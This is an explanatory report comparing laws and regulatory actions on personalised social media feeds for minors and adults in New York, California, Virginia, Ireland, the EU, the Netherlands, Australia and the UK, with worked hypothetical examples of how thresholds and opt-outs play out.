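A parent alone can't turn on the personalised feed. As ZwillGen explains, the platform must first tell the minor that the law requires parental consent, and get the minor's permission to contact a parent. It must then identify itself to the parent and explain that the child can use the service without the feed. The method it uses must be reasonably likely to establish that the person consenting is the parent.

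According to Crowell & Moring, parents must also go through an age check, and either the parent or the child can withdraw consent at any time. A 16-year-old can therefore refuse the feed even if the parent approves of it. The Act does not require platforms to give consenting parents special access to the child's data.

Industry groups say the state is replacing parents' judgment with its own. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, told the attorney general that parents already had tools for setting time limits and blocking sites, and called the proposed rules "one-size-fits-all". Parents in New York still decide whether a child who wants a personalised feed can have one. But the feed is off by default, and a parent who doesn't object to personalised feeds may not bother with an age check to turn one on. CCIA also asked the state to accept the consent methods in COPPA, the federal children's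 privacy law, and ZwillGen says the final rules accept them in certain circumstances.

CCIA also objected to the word "addictive", because the main American psychiatric manual recognises no disorder called social media addiction. This is a fair criticism of the law's name, but it has little bearing on how the law works, since the definition does not depend on addiction.

### Notifications and penalties

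Platforms also need parental consent to send a minor notifications about an addictive feed between midnight and 6 a.m. The New York State Senate's *Overnight notifications* (2026) sets those hours in Eastern time. CCIA had objected that companies would need to track each device's location to know the local time. Because the hours are fixed, a company only needs to know that the user is in New York, which it must already know to comply with the feed rule. The rule on notifications covers only those "concerning an addictive feed", so platforms can presumably still send overnight alerts about a friend's private message without consent.

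The attorney general enforces the Act. The remedies in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1508* (2024) include civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation and damages, and the section also requires the attorney general to run a website for complaints. If a court counted each affected child as one violation, a company that wrongly showed the feed to 20,000 children could face up to $100 million in penalties.

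Meta has separately accepted some similar limits. On 25 August 2026 it settled claims brought by 48 states, including New York, over its platforms' effects on teenagers. Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta's Historic Settlement With State Attorneys General* compares the terms with New York's rules. Meta must turn off teenagers' push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., three hours longer than New York requires. The settlement is weaker on feeds. Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed and prompt them to switch, but they can keep the personalised one. From late January, teenagers on Instagram in New York will need a parent's consent for a personalised feed, while teenagers in Ohio will not.

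### The 20% test

New York's restrictions apply only to services that offer an addictive feed as a "significant part" of the service. The final rules define this as 20% or more of the time monthly active users spend on the platform, measured over any six-month period, according to Inside Privacy. Crowell & Moring instead refers to 20% of "user traffic interactions", but ZwillGen and NetChoice both describe a share of time. The legislature's findings also support that reading, since the New York State Senate said the law would not burden services where users spend "a relatively small portion of their time" on the feed.

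Lowenstein Sandler reports that the rules exempt platforms with fewer than 5 million monthly active users or fewer than 20,000 minors, unless minors are their main audience. EPIC had opposed a complete exemption for small services, arguing that their feeds can harm children too. It wanted to spare small services the cost of age checks but still require them to protect any user they knew was a minor.

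Suppose Lantern, the hypothetical photo-sharing network with a chronological main feed and a personalised discover feed, now has 6 million monthly users in New York, including 300,000 minors. The size exemption therefore does not apply. The table shows how its users spend their time, in millions of hours.

| Month | Followed accounts | Search and messages | Discover feed | Total | Discover share |
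|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 26.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 40.0 | 15% |
| March | 25.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 40.0 | 17% |
| April | 24.4 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 40.0 | 19% |
| May | 24.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 40.0 | 20% |
| June | 23.6 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 40.0 | 21% |
| July | 23.2 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 40.0 | 22% |
| August | 28.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 24% |

Only Lantern's discover feed counts as addictive. From February to July, users spent 45.6 million of their 240 million hours on it, or 19%, so Lantern was below the 20% threshold even though the feed's share had passed 20% in June and July. From March to August, they spent 51.6 million of 250 million hours on it, or 20.6%, so the Act covers Lantern.

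The result depends heavily on which feeds Lantern counts. If it had ranked posts from followed accounts by how likely each user was to look at them, that feed would also have been addictive, and the share would have been 80% in both periods. Large social networks that rank their main feeds by prediction are probably well above the threshold, so the test matters mostly to services like Lantern, where personalisation is a minor feature.

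Lantern must also decide when time on the discover feed ends. A user might tap a photo there, open the photographer's profile and browse it for ten minutes. Excluding 1.7 million hours of such browsing from discover time would bring the March-to-August share below 20%, so a company near that threshold has a reason to choose the counting method that lowers its share.

The calculation includes adults' time as well as minors'. Suppose minors account for 5% of the hours from February to July and spend 60% of their time on the discover feed, while adults spend just under 17% of theirs. The overall share is still 19%, and Lantern can keep showing the feed to children without asking anyone. A threshold based on minors' time would fit the law's purpose better, but the company would have to identify which users were minors before it could tell whether the law applied.

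Counting interactions could give yet another answer. If Lantern's users liked, shared or commented 500 million times from March to August, but only 75 million of those interactions were on the discover feed, the feed's share would be 15%. People often scroll through recommended posts without interacting with them, so a test based on time will tend to cover more services than one based on interactions.

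NetChoice calls the threshold "unmeasurable" because no platform can know its share in advance, and says this gives the attorney general wide discretion to decide afterwards who broke the law. The first claim is exaggerated. A company can log how long people spend on each feed, and Lantern could have seen its share rising for months. But on 1 August it could not have known whether its share for the six months ending four weeks later would pass 20%, and it can't set up certified age checks at short notice. A growing service would be wise to prepare well before it reaches the threshold.

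### California's two laws

SB 976, which California passed in 2024, also bars platforms from showing minors an addictive feed unless a parent gives verifiable consent. As passed, it applies only to users the platform actually knows are minors until the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027, a platform must reasonably determine that a user is not a minor before showing them the feed without a parent's consent. California's age requirement takes effect 24 days before New York's.

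California's law also restricts notifications at night and during school hours, while New York's ban applies only at night. Freshfields' *Preliminary rulemaking update on Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction* notes that the restricted hours follow the user's local time zone. California also requires platforms to publish certain figures each year.

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law banning personalised recommendation feeds and autoplay for under-16s, as part of a package of 13 bills, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*. Stanciuc contrasts the ban with the EU's approach, which lets users choose their feed.

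If the new ban has no parental exception and SB 976 stays as it is, a parent could turn on a personalised feed for a 16-year-old but not for a 15-year-old. Platforms would no longer need to identify a younger child's parents, but they would have to distinguish 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds as well as minors from adults.

The autoplay ban fills a gap that feed laws usually leave, because a child may find a chronological feed just as hard to stop watching as a personalised one if each video starts automatically.

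### Virginia's time limit

Virginia's SB 854, which was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, limits under-16s to one hour a day on each platform by default. Only a parent's verifiable consent can change the limit. Digital Policy Alert's *Amendments to Consumer Data Protection Act to Prohibit Addictive Social Media Feeds* says the law also bans addictive feeds for minors, but that ban seems to come from an earlier version of the bill, and the law as passed probably restricts only time. Up to February 2025, the site's timeline describes a bill to prohibit addictive feeds, but its entry for the bill's passage in March describes a bill to regulate social media platforms.

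A 14-year-old who spends two hours a day on one video app would be limited to one hour in Virginia, but the platform could fill all of it with personalised recommendations. In New York, they would lose the recommendations but could watch for as long as they liked. If their use fell by 35%, as it did among users of the Indian app who switched to random videos, they would still watch for 78 minutes a day.

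Virginia's limit therefore cuts time on an app more reliably, but it does nothing about a feed that shows a child one dieting video after another. It also applies to each platform separately, so a child with three apps could spend three hours a day on them. Meta's settlement avoids this for Meta's own products by setting a combined default limit of two hours a day.

New York has also passed a law requiring platforms to show a warning when someone uses an "addictive feature", starting on 1 January 2027. The warning includes the statement that excessive use "may be associated with significant mental health harms" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1521*, 2026). The law doesn't restrict feeds or time, so users can continue scrolling after reading the warning.

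### Ireland's stricter proposal

*Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025* (Murphy and Coppinger, 2025), an Irish private members' bill from June 2025 similar to the 2026 bill of the same name, would go further than any of these American laws. It would ban recommender systems on video-sharing platforms for under-18s and anyone of unknown age, and its explanatory memorandum mentions no exception for parental consent.

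Adults would have to opt in to recommendations based on profiling or sensitive personal data. Before they opted in, the platform would have to explain in plain language how the system worked and give them an easy way to change it. An adult who wanted a personalised feed would have to establish their age and then choose the feed, whereas in New York a platform can turn the feed on once it has checked that the user is an adult.

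The bill takes its definition of a recommender system from the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers almost any automated ordering. Read literally, the bill would bar a video platform from showing search results, or even a list of new videos from followed accounts, to a 17-year-old or to an adult who refused an age check. Murphy and Coppinger presumably did not intend this. The bill would have the minister instruct Ireland's media regulator to write the restrictions into its online safety code, and the regulator might be able to clarify them there.

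## Letting users switch personalised ranking off

New York and California switch personalised feeds off for children unless a parent agrees. The European Union and Australia leave the decision to users, including adults. The EU has required the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling since 2023, and Australia's Parliament voted for a similar choice in November 2026. The effect depends heavily on how easily people can find the switch and whether the app remembers their setting.

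### The EU's two rules

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies. A platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions, including which criteria count most and why. If it offers more than one version of a feed, it must let users choose between them and switch at any time. The control must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the service where the feed appears.

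Article 38 requires platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide an option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Instagram, for example, ranks its main feed and Reels, its short videos, separately, so each needs its own option. A smaller platform with a single personalised feed only has to explain how that feed works.

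Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* discloses the signals behind each prediction. To estimate whether someone will open a reel in full screen, for example, the system uses how often they have opened the app in the past week, how many reels they have opened that way before, and whether they are on the web, Android or iOS. Users can learn from this what the company records, but few could use it to change their feed, so the right to switch personalised ranking off is more useful in practice.

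### Why the alternative need not be chronological

Article 38 bars the alternative feed from using predictions about the viewer's interests but does not prescribe an order, so a platform can sort posts by date, by total likes or at random. When TikTok introduced its option in 2023, it said that European feeds without personalisation would show popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. TikTok described its chronological feeds of friends and followed accounts separately.

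Under Australia's plan, users who opt out would see posts from the friends and creators they follow, but the government has not decided how platforms must order those posts. The table applies the EU rule and the Australian plan to four feeds.

| Feed | EU option without profiling | Australian opt-out feed, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Yes | Yes |
| Followed accounts, ordered by predicted interest | No | Not settled |
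| Most popular videos in the country | Yes | Probably not |
| Random videos | Yes | Probably not |

The difference is greatest on video apps. Someone who joins one and follows nobody could watch popular clips under the EU rule, but might find an almost empty feed under the Australian plan. But popular clips come from strangers, and some people switch feeds to avoid seeing strangers' posts.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

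In 2025 Facebook and Instagram both had a feed without profiling, but Meta had made it hard to reach. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital-rights group, users had to find it behind a logo and lost direct access to features such as private messages when they chose it. The apps also returned to the personalised feed whenever someone reopened them or moved between sections.

Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, in April 2025, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Meta refused to change the design, and talks failed. In September Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for a provisional order, using a fast procedure because the Netherlands was about to hold parliamentary elections.

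The court ruled against Meta on 2 October. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Users choose a non-profiled feed deliberately, and opening another section of the app does not deliberately reverse that choice, so Meta could not treat it as cancelled. Making people choose again every time they opened the app caused "choice fatigue". Someone who opens Instagram eight times a day would have had to make the same choice about 240 times a month. The court held that this design conflicted with Articles 27 and 38, and with Article 25, which prohibits manipulative interface designs (dark patterns).

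The court gave Meta two weeks to carry out two orders for Dutch users:

- It had to keep a user's choice of feed when they moved around the app or closed and reopened it.
- It had to make the option directly and easily accessible on Instagram's Android home page, on Facebook's home page and in the Reels sections of both services.

The court pointed to Meta's own comment sections as a model. Users there could tap "For you" or "Latest". Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

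Meta argued that any order should end after the elections, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both points, the order would have expired before Meta had to change anything. Meta also said the matter belonged to the European Commission and other regulators, not national courts. But the Commission has issued no guidance on how platforms should build the control that Article 27 requires, so Bits of Freedom had little to rely on besides the national courts.

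On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended the orders until the end of the year. Dutch voters therefore went to the polls without the new controls, even though the election had been the reason for the urgency. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, half the minimum time it had said it needed. Technical problems delayed the changes until at least mid-March for around 4% of users.

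Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), decided on 10 March, dealt mainly with urgency and penalties, because by the appeal hearing Meta had stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the Digital Services Act. Meta said it would contest that finding in full proceedings. The judges kept the orders in place and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, although Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At the daily rate, Meta would reach the new limit in 100 days instead of 50, after which further delay would add nothing to the penalty under this order.

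Bits of Freedom argued that a small downward arrow beside "For You" on Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure, but the judges thought users would recognise it as a menu. Bits of Freedom also complained that people who chose the non-profiled feed lost important functions, but the court did not rule on this because the group had not attached a claim to it. A platform might therefore still try to discourage switching by making the alternative feed less convenient, a tactic that New York's law restricts.

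Bits of Freedom announced in May 2026 that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The court will not reassess the facts, but Fabbri thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how other EU countries apply Articles 27 and 38. The orders protect only users in the Netherlands, so a user in Belgium has the same rights under the Act but no court order requiring Meta to remember their choice.

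### Australia's duty of care

Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act passed on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The Labor government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate and accepted some of their amendments the day before. The communications minister has announced a 12-month transition, so the main duty should apply from about November 2027.

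The Act requires online services to find and reduce foreseeable risks before people get hurt (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). It replaces a mix of industry codes and safety rules. The duty extends to games, apps and AI chatbots, and the Act bars chatbots from building emotional intimacy with children. Low-risk services, such as a café's website, are exempt.

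The September draft required a service to ensure a safe online environment only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which meant weighing the risk of harm against the costs and benefits of reducing it. A large platform that could cheaply stop recommending self-harm videos to a child would have little excuse for continuing, but it would have a better defence if the only remedy was expensive and prevented very little harm.

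Services must also assess their risks in writing every year. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that they must identify major design changes, such as introducing endless scrolling, that create new harms. These assessments could reveal a problem before the regulator receives complaints, but each company writes its own and has an interest in finding low risks.

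### Different protection for children and adults

For under-18s, the duty covers harmful design features as well as harmful material and conduct. For adults, it covers serious harms, which in the September draft included sexual violence, physical violence, harassment and encouragement of suicide. Michael Davis, writing for UTS about that draft, objected that it contained no duty to protect adults from harmful design. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) describes the same division in the law Parliament passed.

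Suppose two sisters, aged 17 and 19, both lose sleep because they can't stop watching recommended videos about dieting. The platform must protect the younger sister from the feed's design and from material that promotes eating disorders. The older sister may be at no less risk. She can switch off personalised ranking, but the main duty probably doesn't help her unless the videos fall into one of the serious categories.

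Davis read the draft as requiring platforms to remove recommender systems altogether for under-16s, because it treated these systems as inherently harmful. He expected many companies to remove them for 16- and 17-year-olds too, as the simplest way to comply. Parliament later amended the draft, so his reading may not fit every part of the final law. Under-16s already can't hold accounts on the main social networks, so any such rule would mostly affect services outside the minimum-age law, including games.

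For 16- and 17-year-olds, the promised choice of feed could conflict with the duty of care. The government has promised everyone over 16 a choice of feed, including the right to keep personalised recommendations, but the duty of care requires platforms to protect everyone under 18 from harmful design. A cautious company might refuse to give a 17-year-old the personalised feed, and the government would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

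### My Feed, My Way

Under the feed control plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), social media platforms would notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or the accounts they follow. Communications minister Anika Wells said platforms would have to respect that choice when people opened the app, which is what the Dutch court required of Meta.

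The Act leaves this control to rules made by the minister, who can specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work. The government was consulting on those rules in November, so platforms don't know exactly what they will have to build. A future minister could also change the rules without a new Act. Davis called the mechanism cumbersome and relatively inflexible, and thought the general obligation to manage risks might have been enough with good guidance from the regulator.

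The September announcement described two options but not what happens if a user dismisses the notification without choosing either. The rules will have to specify this. If the personalised feed stays on, the system is an opt-out with a reminder. If it goes off, platforms will have to persuade people to turn it back on, and many more users will probably end up with the non-personalised feed.

The US embassy told the Australian government in September that it was concerned about "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". The announced plan lets people keep recommendations rather than forcing a chronological feed on them. But the minister will decide the details, so the embassy's concern about what the rules might require is not unreasonable.

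Some Australian critics wanted users to have more control over recommendations. The Greens' *Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails* (2026) described a bill that would have made algorithmic feeds opt-in. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026) thought an all-or-nothing switch would suit few people, since some want a limited number of recommendations alongside posts from accounts they follow. The expert also pointed out that the draft did not let users, including children, control who the platform recommends their posts to.

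Opting out also doesn't stop a company from collecting data. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* warns that a platform can keep profiling someone whose recommended feed is off. Article 38 has the same limit, because it restricts the data used to build a feed but not everything else a company does with that data. People who opt out for privacy may gain less than they expect.

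### Fines, lawsuits and opposition

The maximum fine for breaching the duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court decides the actual amount. The 5% figure is greater for companies with turnover above A$2.184 billion. The government originally proposed only the fixed sum, which would have been small for the largest technology companies.

The Greens also obtained a right for individuals and groups to sue platforms that breach their duty, and an external complaints body that should be quicker than a court. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said the original framework gave people who had already suffered harm no dedicated way to seek compensation (quoted in So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The new right probably suits the younger sister in the earlier example better than it suits an adult, because an adult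 who blamed a feed's addictive design would first have to identify a duty that the platform had broken.

Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if the conservatives win the 2028 election. The duty might then be in force for little more than a year. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vague definitions of harm combined with large fines would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. That objection applies more to the duty about harmful material than to the feed control, which removes no content and lets users keep their current feed.

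### How many people switch

Few useful figures exist on how many Europeans have chosen a non-profiled feed. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* describes adoption as modest but gives no number. The Commission was still looking for this information in August 2025, when it invited bids for research on how often users change their recommendation settings.

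Low take-up could result equally from a lack of demand or from how companies present the option, but technology companies have interpreted it as proof that people don't want the option. Suppose 200,000 of a platform's million users would prefer a feed without profiling. If one in ten of them finds the setting, and half of those give up because it keeps resetting, only 10,000 keep using the feed. Take-up is then 1%, even though 20% of users wanted to switch. To measure demand, a platform would need to ask users directly and save their answers.

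In September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave a different argument against letting users switch ranking off. He told Australian journalists that when people do so, their engagement can fall by as much as 50% and their satisfaction drops sharply. He also said that chronological feeds become "overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". The last point is plausible, and the eSafety Commissioner has raised a similar concern about chronological feeds.

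The engagement figure is harder to interpret. It is an upper limit, and if it comes from people who chose to switch, they may differ from those who kept personalised ranking. A fall in engagement is believable, since randomised experiments mostly find one too. But Australian lawmakers consider heavy use part of the problem, and some users may want to use the platform less. The drop in satisfaction is stronger evidence for Mosseri's side.

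Instagram earns money from advertising, so the engagement figure is also a financial reason for it to discourage switching. If a law only requires an option to exist, the company can hide it. Requiring a prompt prevents this, but the company still writes the prompt unless the rules specify the wording. It could describe the personalised feed as "recommended for you" and the other as "limited", or show the personalised option as a bright button and the other as grey text.

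Repeated prompts can also undo a persistent choice. The Dutch orders require Meta to keep a user's selection, but they do not stop it from regularly asking that user to reconsider. Someone who declines 20 times and then accepts once, perhaps by accident, will return to the personalised feed and stay there, because the app now saves that choice instead. Australia's rules could prevent this by limiting how often a platform may ask.

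Changing the default would have a larger effect than any prompt, because it would also reach people who ignore their settings. Macquarie University's article favours making the safer setting the default, and Ireland's proposed bill would do so for adults by keeping profiling off unless they opt in. Companies would then have to persuade users to turn it on. The change would also move many people who are content with their recommendations to a feed they might like less, at least until they turned profiling back on.

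## Duties based on the risks a feed creates

An off switch works the same way whether a feed shows gardening tips or extreme diets, but the EU's Digital Services Act also has duties that depend on the harm a service might do. The largest platforms must look for risks in their own services and reduce them. These platforms have the same duties even if they sort every post by date, and they can keep a highly personalised feed if they deal with the risks. The UK has a similar system for protecting children.

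### How Articles 34 and 35 work

The duties apply to the very large platforms and search engines that must also offer a feed without profiling. The threshold is 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. Once the Commission designates a service, the company has four months to comply. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and Google Search among the designated services.

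Article 34 requires each company to identify and assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design of its service, the way it functions or the way people use it. The Act groups these risks under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental wellbeing

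The company must consider how severe and likely each risk is, and what contributes to it. The Act's list of contributing factors begins with the design of recommender systems, followed by content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices. The company must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

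The Commission used that last requirement against TikTok in April 2024. TikTok Lite, an app TikTok had launched in France and Spain, gave users points for watching and liking videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction before the launch, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

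Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found. The Act's examples include changing the interface, testing and adapting recommender systems, and adding age checks or parental controls. The company chooses among them, and an independent auditor reviews its work every year. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it decides that the company has done too little.

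The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk. A company that finds that its feed shows dieting videos to vulnerable teenagers has to decide for itself how many are too many, and may not learn for years whether the Commission agrees.

### The guidelines on minors

Smaller platforms have a simpler duty. Article 28 requires any platform that minors can use to take proportionate measures to protect their privacy, safety and security, unless a micro or small enterprise runs the platform. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on this duty. As Galissaire explains, the guidelines suggest making minors' accounts private by default, adapting recommender systems to reduce exposure to harmful content, and turning off features that can contribute to excessive use.

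The guidelines also advise platforms to give more weight to what children say they want to see than to how they behave. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28, so a company that ignores them needs a good explanation. National regulators enforce the article against most platforms, while the Commission supervises the very large ones.

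### TikTok's addictive design

The Commission's main investigation into TikTok began in February 2024, according to Scottish Legal News' *EU investigation concludes TikTok is too addictive*. It produced no findings on addictive design until 2026, when the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against the company. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law.

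The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out the preliminary findings of 6 February on infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission considered that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm its users, including vulnerable adults. It argued that a constant supply of new videos can put people into an "autopilot mode" that weakens their self-control.

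PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* reported that investigators were concerned about how much minors used TikTok at night and how often people reopened it. They also cited internal documents and scientific research, according to Particle.news' *EU Finds TikTok’s Addictive Design Likely Breaches Digital Services Act*. They thought users could easily ignore the screen-time tools and that the parental controls were too complex.

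The survey of TikTok users suggested that heavy use alone is a poor sign of addiction. Night-time use by children is still a good reason for a company to investigate, and Article 34 requires the company to do so. The Commission therefore has to prove only that TikTok assessed the risk poorly or did too little about it, not that the app made anyone ill.

The Commission wanted TikTok to change the basic design of its service, for example by gradually disabling features such as infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system (quoted in Computer Weekly's *European Commission*). TikTok rejected the findings as completely false. In July the Commission issued a second set of findings, on protections for minors' accounts.

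### The "rabbit hole" findings

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's For You feed. The feed recommends more of the kinds of video a person interacts with, and the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* argues that this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told journalists that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system before, and that they knew of no similar case elsewhere (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

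Investigators in the TikTok case were concerned with repeated exposure to videos, not with getting them removed. They deliberately studied videos that were legal and broke none of TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which one official called the "least harmful" category.

A platform's usual safety figures would not reveal that a feed was concentrating one kind of video on a small group of users. Suppose a million teenagers each watch 200 videos a day, and 2% of those views, or 4 million, are of dieting videos. If the views are spread evenly, each teenager sees four. If the feed instead directs 3 million of them to 20,000 teenagers, each of those teenagers sees 150, three-quarters of what they watch, while the others see about one each. Dieting videos make up 2% of views in both cases. A law that only tests whether the feed is personalised would also treat the two cases alike.

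According to Martin, the Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. The Commission found that TikTok had failed to analyse them properly, and that its safeguards did not work:

- TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, which are meant to vary the feed, were ineffective.
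- Refreshing the feed helped only briefly.
- Tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

The Commission's use of TikTok's risk assessments creates a problem for the whole system. A company that writes a frank assessment gives the regulator evidence against itself, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer a vague one.

TikTok may have better evidence on whether dispersion works. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok had placed him in a control group of about 10% of its users and withheld from them changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with everyone else could show what the changes achieved, but outside researchers can't make that comparison.

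The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch a video. This would probably help someone who lingers on upsetting videos without wanting more of them. It would do less for a teenager with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos, so TikTok would still need to limit how often it recommends similar videos.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Commission officials said they were also looking at other platforms.

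### Ofcom's rules on children's recommendations

Ofcom's codes on protecting children, in force since July 2025, are more specific. A service that children are likely to use must first assess its risks to them. The most harmful kinds of material are pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Under the codes, if the service has a recommender system and a medium or high risk of carrying such material, it should keep posts likely to contain it out of children's recommendations. For other categories, such as bullying and violent content, it can show the posts less prominently instead.

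A company can use different methods if it can show that they meet its legal duties. If it fails to meet those duties, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The recommender is therefore part of the trigger, as it is for Category 1. But here Ofcom combines it with the service's level of risk, and the resulting duty concerns the recommender itself. A company also has a clearer idea of what to do than under Article 35. It can train a classifier to find posts that promote self-harm and set a low threshold for keeping them out of children's feeds.

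That method assesses posts one at a time, so it would probably miss most of the videos in the November case, which can look harmless individually. Ofcom recognises that material shaming people's bodies or promoting hopelessness can harm children, but many of the clips the Commission studied would not fit that description.

The UK government's consultation on children's use of the internet closed in May 2026, and by September the government had announced a social media ban for under-16s, which LaCasse mentions alongside Australia's in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Once such a ban applies, Ofcom's rules on recommendations will matter mainly for 16- and 17-year-olds on the services it covers, and for younger children on other services.

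### The Digital Fairness Act and adults

On 11 November 2026, five days after the rabbit-hole findings, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this act and the KIDS Act, proposed in September, would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The proposal would extend specific rules on addictive design to adults, though mostly by letting them opt out. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would have to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that a company could reasonably foresee would do so. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that Article 17 names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. A personalised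 feed might also meet the general test, but a company could argue that ranking helps people find what they want.

Adults already have some protection, since Articles 34 and 35 cover everyone's mental wellbeing and both sets of TikTok findings on design mention vulnerable adults. But those articles bind only very large services. The new Act would apply to businesses of any size that target EU consumers, including streaming services and games.

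Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital-rights network EDRi, thinks the switch puts too much of a burden on users and compares it to cookie banners. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in. That figure excludes people who opposed any action, so it doesn't measure what the public as a whole wants.

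Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that companies might use the switch as a defence. If a feature were manipulative enough to break the Act's general ban on unfair practices, the company could reply that anyone who disliked it was free to turn it off. It is still unclear how the two rules relate.

Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026)). It is therefore unlikely to bind companies before 2028. The Commission could then investigate widespread breaches itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

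### Turning risks into fixed rules

The KIDS Act would replace some of the open-ended duties toward minors with firm requirements. Officials told journalists that the Act's rule on engagement signals came directly from the TikTok investigation. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Article 10 would require recommender systems to give most weight to the preferences minors state. Recommendations based on implicit signals, such as how long a minor watches a video, would be off by default. Platforms would also have to protect minors from content that becomes risky through repetition.

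The Commission's proposed age limit in effect depends on a service's features, while the rules on how a service must treat the minors it admits depend on harm. Under-15s could not open their own accounts on a social network or video-sharing platform that poses a risk to them. A service would count as a risk if it had any one of five features, which include a recommender system based on profiling, livestreaming to an open audience, and interface features that enable uninterrupted viewing. No regulator would need to examine what the feed recommends, so a personalised feed of chess lessons would meet the test just as TikTok's would.

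### Certainty, cost, speed and political pressure

A feature test is easier for a company to apply than a risk-based duty, since engineers can check what data a feed uses. TikTok has no similar way to check how many videos about sadness in a row would break Article 35. The benefit of this uncertainty is that a platform can't escape the Article 34 duty by switching ranking methods, and it must consider risks that lawmakers never thought of, including those of a chronological feed.

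Risk duties cost more per company because each very large platform needs yearly assessments and audits. The regulator also needs expertise, and Commission officials said they had spent two and a half years building their investigatory tools. But a few large companies and one regulator bear the expense, whereas New York's rule makes adults go through an age check to get a personalised feed.

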